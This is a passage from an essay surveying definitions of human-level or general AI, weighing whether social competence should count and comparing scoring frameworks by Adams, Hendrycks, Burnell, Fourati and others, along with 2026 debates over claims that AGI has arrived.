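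A hypothetical alien has never met another mind. It lives for 100,000 years on an empty planet, keeps careful notes, and works out chemistry, calculus and the orbits of its moons. When a disaster threatens its home, it designs a shelter unlike anything it has built before. It does not know how to comfort or persuade anyone, or what a lie is.

It would be strange to deny that this alien is generally intelligent, because it learns and solves many kinds of new problems. It could score very high under Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success across many environments but does not require a society.

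Such a creature may be possible, even though human science took many generations and no single person could have rediscovered it all. That limit may reflect our short lives and poor memories more than anything about intelligence. With no critics to catch its errors, the alien would probably cling to some bad theories for a very long time. But it could still discover some of its errors without another scientist, for example when a shelter it built collapses.

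Octopuses and their relatives come closest to a real example of intelligence without social competence. Many live short, mostly solitary lives, get little or no parental care and sometimes eat each other, but some octopuses use tools, solve problems and play. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species. Those living on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied, tended to have larger brains than those in open water. Sociable species did not have larger brains than solitary ones, and if anything their brains were slightly smaller.

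Basava and colleagues describe a theory that may help explain why octopuses have not developed science. Learning by trial and error is slow, so an animal without teachers has to start using what it knows early and can't have a long childhood. In their model, only animals that rely very heavily on learning from one another reach the runaway growth of knowledge seen in humans. Society therefore looks like the practical route to high intelligence for short-lived animals. A machine that can run for years, or copy what it has learned into its successor, is not limited by a short life in this way.

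Some people are also much better at other kinds of reasoning than at social reasoning. In 1999 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested a mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist, all with Asperger syndrome and all very successful. They had trouble judging people's thoughts and feelings from photographs of their eyes, but did very well on problems about physical mechanisms. Judging photographs is only a small part of social competence, so the results don't show that these men lacked the rest.

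Brain injury can also separate intelligence from social competence, though the result is more puzzling. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. After surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain, his IQ remained well above average, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. He could still reason well about social problems in tests, but he struggled to run his own life, even to decide where to eat, so his impairment wasn't purely social.

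All of these people grew up among others and learned to speak from them. Their cases show that an adult can reason well without being equally good with people, but not that such reasoning could develop in isolation. The only examples that support that possibility are the imaginary alien and the octopus, which falls well short of human ability.

The alien might learn to deal with people quickly if it met any. Social competence would then be something a general intelligence can acquire, rather than something it must already have. Until the alien had acquired that competence, it would be very bad at mediating office disputes, and a definition of human-level AI that covers office work should exclude it.

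### Whether social intelligence is a separate ability

Psychologists have argued for most of a century about whether social intelligence is only general intelligence applied to people. If it is, a definition of human-level AI hardly needs to mention it, because any system with enough general ability would have it too.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general ability, or *g*. Early tests of social intelligence measured little beyond it. In 1937 Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein concluded that the leading test mostly measured skill with words.

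Newer tests do somewhat better. Carolyn MacCann and colleagues (2014) gave 688 students tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions, along with standard tests of other abilities. They found the best fit when they treated emotional intelligence as one of several broad abilities, all related to general ability (*g*) but distinct from it. Critics reply that many questions about emotions have no provably correct answer, so the tests may reward agreement with the majority or with the experts who wrote the answer key.

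Humphrey proposed a more direct approach in a postscript to his paper. He wanted a laboratory test in which the subject could reach a goal only by adapting to a partner that kept changing in response, which he suggested could be a "social robot". If he was right about the origins of intelligence, this test of social skill should also be a test of high-level intelligence.

Weidmann, Yixian Xu and Deming ran a similar experiment in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (2025). People led teams of AI agents through a problem-solving task and separately led teams of humans. Their scores with the agents correlated at 0.81 with their effect on the human teams. The best leaders did better on tests of both social intelligence and abstract reasoning, which is partly what Humphrey predicted. But the team-player experiment found no link with IQ, so the answer seems to depend on which social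 task researchers choose.

Even a perfect correlation between general intelligence and social competence in people would not show that a machine needs social competence to be generally intelligent. Human abilities may be correlated because the same genes, health and schooling affect all of them, and an AI system has none of these.

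## How learning, tasks and social competence are combined in one definition

Social skill tends to go with other abilities in people, but not necessarily in machines, so anyone who thinks human-level AI needs social competence has to include it in the definition. Groups of researchers did this in 2012, 2025 and 2026, each with a long list of human abilities that includes learning, planning and some form of social skill. The lists are similar, but they give social skill very different amounts of space, and the groups turn scores into a verdict in different ways.

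### Fourteen areas and a cup of coffee

Adams and colleagues developed their map of human-level AGI around a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They wanted a common plan that researchers with rival approaches could use to compare progress. One axis of the map follows Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from handling objects to reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who held that children develop through speech, help from parents and teachers, and the books and tools of their culture. Full human-level intelligence is in the corner where both kinds of development are complete, so a system can't reach it through individual reasoning alone.

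The map comes with a list of 14 competency areas: perception, attention, memory, reasoning, planning, motivation, emotion, learning, communication, social interaction, modelling of self and other, physical action, building and creation, and quantitative skill. Social interaction includes appropriateness, social inference, cooperation and competition. Theory of mind is listed under modelling of self and other, while social planning, social attention and social organisation appear under three other areas.

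Learning is also one area, with five forms: imitation, reinforcement, dialogue, study of books and other media, and experiment. Adams and colleagues add a general requirement that new tasks must not need reprogramming. They expect the learning tasks to make it harder for a bundle of narrow programs to succeed, because the bundle would have to include programs that can learn a great deal themselves.

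They mention seven test scenarios but describe six. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment test, which marks the far corner of the map. In the six they describe, a system learns unfamiliar video games, attends a preschool, works through a primary-school reading course, retells stories and scenes, attends a high school, or makes coffee in a stranger's house.

The high-school scenario tests learning, complex tasks and social competence together. The system joins a real class as a character on a big screen and must progress through the textbook as the students do. Student surveys help measure its social performance. Adams and colleagues also suggest measuring how its presence affects the students' own learning. This is an unusually good test of social competence because it measures the system's effect on other people, whereas a false-belief story only tests whether the system can answer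 a question about them.

The coffee scenario comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever manage it. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but can't have physical help. It also has to notice if it has come to the wrong door or isn't welcome. Adams and colleagues think a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice. The social part is fairly easy, since the householder has already agreed to the test.

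Neither scenario would show whether a system could settle a dispute between two colleagues. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not fully cover negotiation, joint decisions and leadership.

Adams and colleagues suggest judging progress by the share of areas in which a system does well on tasks in several scenarios. They would consider 25% interesting and 50% very substantial progress, and at 90% the system's creators could claim to be "almost there". Thirteen of the 14 areas is 93%, so a system could be "almost there" without any ability at social interaction. They offer the percentages only as a rough guide, and think their list of areas is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI.

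### Ten domains of ten points

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical research into which test scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. To score an AI, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities into domains worth ten points each.

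| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
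| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, and the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for only these two. The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model by hand, though two graders may disagree. Recent models would probably do better in some domains. For example, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it can work out unstated rules from feedback, which GPT-5 could not do in these tests.

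The definition gives learning a good deal of weight. "Adaptation", a part of reasoning, is worth only one point and is defined narrowly. Its standard test is a card game in which the player must work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong". But the whole domain of long-term memory storage also concerns learning, which brings the total to at least 11 points. In one sample task, the system must format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week, much as the office assistant must remember the new spending rules.

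Hendrycks and colleagues object to engineers using a very long prompt to make up for a model's lack of long-term memory, a practice they call a "capability contortion". They argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. However, their sample tasks test only behaviour, so an assistant without long-term memory might pass them by keeping good notes.

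Social competence has much less weight. Theory of mind, which is also part of reasoning, is worth two points. One sample question asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of mouldy crisps is likely to know that they are mouldy. GPT-5 got both points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that interpersonal skills also appear elsewhere, with empathy under common sense and recognising facial emotion under image captioning. The ten domains do not test whether a system can negotiate, persuade or cooperate.

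Long, complex tasks are nearly absent from the definition. Planning is worth one point, and the sample problem is to plan a two-week trip to three cities around available flights and a meeting with a friend. This is deliberate, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure human-level thinking and leave measuring economic value to others. A system could therefore score 100% without showing that it can manage a month-long project.

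GPT-5's score of 57% is measured against someone who has mastered every area tested, not against an ordinary graduate. The sample questions include ones on the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates could answer neither.

### Ten faculties and no total

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier frameworks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance and don't cover all of human cognition. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

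- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition, which each combine several of these, bring the total to ten.

Learning and social cognition are each one of ten faculties. Learning includes forming concepts, practising skills, picking up languages and watching other people. Keeping what one has learned counts as memory. The office assistant fails at learning if it never takes in the new spending rule, and at memory if it knows the rule on Monday but not on Friday. Social cognition includes theory of mind, reading social cues, and skills such as negotiation, so it covers far more of what a mediator does than Hendrycks and colleagues' two points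 do.

Evaluators first test the system, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and finally profile where the system ranks among these adults on each faculty. The tasks should isolate one faculty at a time, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that no system can train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

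The human standard is less demanding than Hendrycks and colleagues' hypothetical person who has mastered every subject, and it is easier to defend because it comes from real people. Burnell and colleagues want every estimate to include a measure of uncertainty, partly because an AI system can give very different answers to the same question. With enough uncertainty, a system at the 48th percentile for social cognition might be no worse than one at the 52nd, even though only the second is above the median.

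They don't combine the ten results into a total. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any faculty would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can. This is plausible but untested, and they say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to practical performance. They also say a good profile can't replace testing the system on the work it is meant to do.

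The framework is more of a plan than a measurement, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues show are of hypothetical systems. They found gaps in existing tests of learning and social cognition, so when they published the framework in March 2026, nobody could reliably profile a system on these two of the definition's three elements. They are working with academic researchers on private tests to close the gaps.

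### Adding up GPT-5's scores

In 2025, GPT-5 scored 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of ten in the ten domains. These scores add up to 57 out of 100, an average of 57%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one of the scores is zero. The minimum is also zero. The same test results therefore put GPT-5 either 57% or 0% of the way to AGI, depending on the aggregation rule.

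Averaging scores means assuming that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Sometimes it does, as when an assistant that is slow at arithmetic uses its knowledge of spreadsheets. But being excellent at calculus won't help it remember what it promised a supplier last week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the total.

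Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to keep a single number while penalising uneven profiles. He uses the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains.
- p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The lower it is, the more the weak scores count.

M(p) is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the minimum as p falls further. For scores of 90 and 10, the four results are 50, 30, 18 and 10. Fourati sees no reason to choose a single value of p, so his coherence score averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1.

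GPT-5 gets a coherence score of 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now publish. He also simulates a system that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% instead of zero on long-term memory storage. Its average is only three points higher, but its coherence score more than doubles, to about 55%. If memory holds back everything else, the coherence score describes the improvement better than the average does.

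A good part of GPT-5's 24% coherence score comes from an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make every mean with p at or below 0 equal zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is therefore 16%, which corresponds to treating a zero as about one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, the geometric mean would have been about 39% and the coherence score about 36%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to say which value is right.

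Fourati points out that his scores are close to the models' results on some difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. But the match is weak evidence, because a percentage on a test depends on how hard the questions are. He also applies the measure to several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but uses 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten domains, so those results can't be used to update GPT-5's 57%.

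Strict aggregation rules also produce strange results for people. A brilliant lawyer who was born deaf and communicates by signing might score zero on auditory processing, which would make both her geometric mean and her minimum zero. Memory is different from hearing because so many other activities depend on it. A good rule would therefore be strict about some abilities and lenient about others, depending on what the definition is for.

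### A system with no theory of mind

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that got zero on theory of mind and full marks on everything else would score 98%. It could not work out that a shopper doesn't know the crisps are mouldy, or that a colleague who missed the meeting hasn't heard the news. Without theory of mind, GPT-5 would have scored 55% instead of 57%.

The loss is still small if one counts every domain where Hendrycks and colleagues say social skill appears. Common sense is worth two points, and visual perception, which includes recognising faces, is worth four. A system that also lost all six of these points, most of which have nothing to do with people, would still score 92%. Being unable to persuade or negotiate would not directly lower the score.

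Fourati's stricter rule barely changes this result. Theory of mind is only a fifth of the reasoning domain, so the system would score 100% in nine domains and 80% in one. Its geometric mean and its coherence score would both be about 98%. Even using the lowest domain score as the overall score would give 80%. An aggregation rule can penalise only weaknesses that produce low domain scores, and this one is largely averaged out within the reasoning domain before the rule applies.

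How a definition divides up abilities can therefore matter more than the rule for combining them. If someone averaged scores on Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, a system with no social cognition would lose ten points. Under their actual standard, falling below the human median on that one faculty would be a significant weakness, no matter how good the system was at the other nine.

Equal weights don't avoid this problem, because each ability's share of the total depends on how the authors divide abilities into categories. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Splitting memory into storage and retrieval doubles its weight, and splitting social skill into understanding people and influencing them would do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues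 accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

In an appendix, Fourati also applies his rule to the narrow abilities. GPT-5's reasoning score then falls from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights, because it scored zero for adaptation. Applying the rule this way would certainly lower the score of a system that lacks theory of mind. But it would also lower the score of an otherwise capable person who is tone-deaf, since judging musical notes is one of the narrow abilities.

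### When one number is enough

These problems matter less if the scores rise and fall together. If every system that beats another at mathematics also beats it at memory and conversation, any sensible set of weights puts the systems in the same order, and one test gives a good idea of how they will rank on the others. If the scores are unrelated, the order depends on the weights.

People who score high on one test tend to score high on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. Researchers estimate the common factor, *g*, by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human scores. Different sets of tests give almost the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, education and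 health.

Psychologists disagree about what produces this pattern. Some think that *g* reflects one underlying capacity, such as the brain's speed or efficiency. Others think that each test draws on many small processes, some of them shared with other tests, or that abilities help one another develop. A single number can be useful in either case, just as a share index is a useful summary of the stock market even though it doesn't cause any company's price to move.

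Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI, using results for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor explained 90% of the variance, far more than in people. This is partly because newer models are better at almost everything, and the figure fell to 77% when he removed the time trend. He also cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found that one factor explained 66% of the variance across 591 models. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than general intelligence.

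Krakauer argues that the factor is weakening as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The 64% figure comes from four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change in structure. Scores close to the maximum could also weaken the correlations, because they leave the best models little room to differ.

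He finds further evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he removes the common factor from the five core benchmarks. Most are negative, with an average of −0.24. An average of about −0.25 would be expected anyway, because all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the common factor, so a model that is above expectation on one has to be below it on others. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science, and school mathematics with programming. This is more interesting because it suggests two groups of skills beneath the common factor.

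One number was therefore a reasonable way to rank the models of that period on these five benchmarks, but that doesn't mean one number can show how close a model is to human level. Suppose three models score 50%, 80% and 100% on mathematics, and 5%, 8% and 10% on memory. The scores are perfectly correlated and a single factor explains all the variance, but even the best model does poorly on memory. The correlation shows that the models rank in the same order on both tests. To find out whether any of them has reached human level, we have to compare them with people on each ability.

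A single score is even harder to justify for social competence, because none of Krakauer's benchmarks tests it. The factor might predict how well a model negotiates, but researchers would have to test this. Until they do, a firm that needs a mediator would do better to set a minimum for each ability the job requires than to rely on any total.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Learning | Complex tasks | Social competence | Reference human | Aggregation rule |
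|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | One of 14 areas, plus a ban on reprogramming for new tasks | Planning is one area, and scenarios combine several | Social interaction is one area, with theory of mind in another | A person developing from birth to adulthood | Share of areas in which the system does well |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | At least 11 points in 100, of which adaptation is 1 | Planning, 1 point | Theory of mind, 2 points, with traces elsewhere | A well-educated adult who has mastered every domain | Sum of ten equal domains, with the profile alongside |
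| Fourati, using the same domains | As above | As above | As above | As above | Average of generalised means from p = −1 to 1 |
| Burnell and colleagues | One of ten faculties | Problem solving is one faculty, with planning in another | Social cognition is one faculty | Representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | None, only a profile against the human sample |

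## Whether general intelligence can be defined at all

Some researchers doubt that AGI can be defined at all. Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, calls it "undefinable" and unlikely ever to be a useful concept, although he had recently written a short book about it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks AGI is too ill-defined for rigorous scientific evaluation, according to the institute's *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*.

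The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AGI to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (4gravitons, 2025) reports her argument that some researchers used to think people had one general intelligence that a machine would have to copy, but scientists now divide intelligence into many capabilities that can occur in different combinations.

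Vallor's argument is a stronger objection to the term "general" than to "human-level". If intelligence is a collection of abilities, researchers can still compare a machine with people on each one, as Burnell and colleagues propose. Other sceptics also object to using humans as the standard.

### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general. They conclude that many definitions of AGI contradict themselves, because these definitions use human ability as the standard for general intelligence.

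Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player in history, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better than he does. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this that humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is just much better than other people. Many animals also do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes. Walking and seeing feel easy only because evolution prepared us for them. People are very good at learning new skills, but on this view only within the range of tasks that mattered to their ancestors.

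In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Universal intelligence is success across every environment that a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis thinks human brains are general in the weaker sense that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

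Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. With limited time, memory and attention, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and we feel general only "because we can't perceive our blind spots".

They are right that Hassabis's test is too easy. A cheap laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable. But the set of all possible problems is a strange standard too, because nearly all of them have no pattern to learn. Someone who can't memorise a random list of a billion numbers isn't a specialist in the way a chess program is. "General" more usually means something between these extremes, namely competence over a wide, stated range of tasks and the ability to learn new ones. Goertzel and Pennachin used the word roughly this way.

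### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no problem-solving method is better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally.

For example, a program might have to predict whether a finance director will approve an expense claim after seeing her approve two others. If every pattern of decisions is equally likely, the probability that she will approve the third is one half. A program that studies the first two decisions will then do no better than one that tosses a coin. Studying past decisions helps only if some patterns are more likely than others, for instance because the director is usually consistent.

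Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this that no system could be good at everything, so a definition that covers every computable task is not feasible. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many.

They list Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, but it gives extra weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The energy argument has a similar weakness, since a system could use more energy on the tasks that carry more weight. Legg and Hutter's measure also ranks agents without setting a pass mark, so it can rank them even if none does well in every environment.

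The case for specialised systems is better as engineering advice. Training a system on one task can make it worse at another, and AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues say the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and do laundry. However, they note that some current models send each request to a specialised part of the network, and a user would reasonably regard such a model as one general system. Some work is also hard to divide. Settling a dispute over late accounts requires knowledge of both accountancy and the two people involved, so two specialists would have to keep explaining the case to each other.

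### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of AGI to be feasible (it describes something possible), consistent (any claim to generality is true) and assessable (researchers can measure progress towards it). They find that every definition in their table fails at least one of these criteria. The table includes the wording of OpenAI's charter twice, once wrongly credited to Morris and her co-authors, and they reject it for a different reason each time.

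Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a proposed replacement for general intelligence, is an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Its measure is how quickly the system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but it drops the word "general" and doesn't use human performance as the benchmark for progress.

SAI doesn't clearly meet their own third condition. They leave "useful" undefined, so evaluators can't tell which tasks beyond human ability count. Speed of learning also depends on which skills the evaluators choose. A system might learn a new game in minutes but need months to learn to deal with a difficult colleague. SAI is also a much higher standard than human-level AI, since a system that equalled the best person at each task but surpassed nobody would not qualify.

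The charge of inconsistency mainly concerns the word "general". A definition of human-level AI can avoid this charge by requiring only that a machine match certain people at certain things. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that the name of a field's final goal matters because the word "human" can narrow what researchers try to build. That is a reason to choose another goal, but it doesn't make "human-level" meaningless.

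One way to compare definitions is to place them on a map with two axes. The first runs from AI that can do tasks to AI that can learn them. The second is scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. An axis for subjective experience was considered but left out because nobody can test for it. The map has no social axis, so two definitions that differ only in whether they require theory of mind can end up at the same point. SAI has to cover persuasion and negotiation, because these are tasks humans can do, but its definition doesn't name them.

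### Which human?

People also differ so much that "human-level" can seem to have no fixed meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) objects that the comparison has no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed allowance of time or tools. It regards "human-level" as a sociological comparison that can't serve as a mathematical definition.

He therefore defines AGI as a relation, which he writes as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B).

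- A is the system.
- T is the family of tasks.
- μ is how often each task comes up.
- Π is the measure of performance.
- B is the budget of computing power, memory, time, data and tools.

A system must satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation and the use of tools, but none requires social competence. For breadth, the system must perform at or above a chosen level on at least a fraction 1 − δ of tasks, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

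Majumdar's first theorem is that whether a system counts as an AGI depends on the mix of tasks. The proof compares a world where the only task is one the system does well with a world where the only task is one it does badly. For example, an office assistant could count as an AGI if all its work was moving records, but not if all its work was settling disputes. The proof requires little more than that the system is better at some tasks than others, which is true of every real system and every person.

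He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can make a system lose its status, but his proof requires a change larger than δ. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the assistant fails 2%. If a new task that it always fails replaces 6% of its work, its failure rate rises to 7.88% and it no longer qualifies. If the new task replaces only 1%, the rate rises to 2.98% and the assistant still qualifies. A very small change can disqualify a system only if it was already very close to the limit.

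The most ambitious result is that no program can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour. By the same theorem, no program can find every faulty accounting program, but firms still test their accounting software. Researchers can likewise test one system on a sample of tasks and report how confident they are. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies here, because it concerns programs that might run forever, while Majumdar's agents have limited time. If the set of tasks were finite, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on all of them.

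Majumdar accepts that a claim about AGI can make sense once it specifies the tasks, the measure and the budget. The human standard can be made definite in the same way. "Taller than average" has no definite meaning until we choose a population, but that doesn't make height undefinable. Burnell and colleagues make such a choice by using a sample of adults. Another sample might be better for some purposes, but theirs is definite enough for an evaluator to find that a system falls short of it.

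### A word that also praises

Two people can agree on every physical fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art, because calling something art is partly a way of praising it. Terms like this both describe and evaluate, so competent speakers never stop disagreeing about how to apply them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called them essentially contested concepts.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) thinks intelligence has several features of what Gallie called an essentially contested concept. It is complex and open to revision, and calling something intelligent is usually a compliment. He leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, including that the rival parties recognise a shared example. Human intelligence would be the obvious example, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't accept that human intelligence is general.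 If Aguilera Briones is right, we can't assume that further evidence about what AI systems can do will end the argument.

Similar concerns led Borhane Blili-Hamelin and co-authors to urge researchers in 2025 to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They argue that the term makes people think they agree when they don't, makes decisions about values look technical, and lets developers put off saying what a system is supposed to be for. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht says that attention to imminent AGI could obscure the effects AI already has.

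These are good reasons to be careful with AGI as a goal, but a bad goal can still be well defined. A concept that involves values can also be measured. Whether someone is poor depends partly on what we think a decent life requires, but a government can set a poverty line and count the people below it. Anyone who thinks the line is too low can argue for a higher one.

Whether to include social competence in a definition of general intelligence is partly a choice, and testing AI systems can't show which choice is right. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts only economically valuable work, which includes negotiating a contract but not comforting a friend.

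### Vague from far away, ambiguous up close

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less worried about definitions. In an interview with TRT World, he said that the differences between them "didn't matter much" when AGI was very far away. He compared the present situation to approaching a surface and starting to see the details of the terrain. On this view, a vague boundary doesn't make an idea meaningless. A traffic law, for example, can require drivers to use headlights from half an hour after sunset, even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night.

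Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes almost the same picture and concludes that we should stop using the term AGI. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When AI was still far from the cloud, the term was useful for distinguishing the systems people hoped for from spam filters and other narrow programs. Today's systems are inside the cloud, because they satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. She would rather talk about specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that is as adaptable as humans.

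The comparison with dusk works only if AGI can be measured on a single scale. Darkness increases steadily, so all sensible cut-offs for it are close together. Definitions of AGI use different measures, such as economic value, speed of learning and similarity to human abilities. Toner points out that a system that is strong in some areas and weak in others could meet one definition long before another. People who announce AGI therefore need to say which scale they are using as well as where on it they draw the line.

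Toner's alternatives would make many conversations clearer, but they still need definitions. "As adaptable as humans", for example, doesn't specify which humans, which skills, or whether the learning has to last.

### The arrival claims of 2026

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. In their view, general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, which they believe current language models have. They don't think it requires perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, or that a machine has to think as people do. Their evidence includes GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test. Goldfeder and colleagues don't think language alone is enough, and cite Wozniak's coffee test.

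Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI even earlier. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of intelligence. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power.

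The cost of Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 gives Bach's objection some support. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, while human participants cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, the cost of the run would pay for roughly 2,000 human attempts. But this counts against Astra only under a definition that limits cost, and most definitions don't.

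OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying people might look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials. Brockman later said he personally thought "we're there".

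On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus wrote in a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* that several reports suggested the model was "a genuine advance", but he objected that this didn't establish Huang's conclusion.

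In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, not all of human intelligence. This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's caution about Astra.

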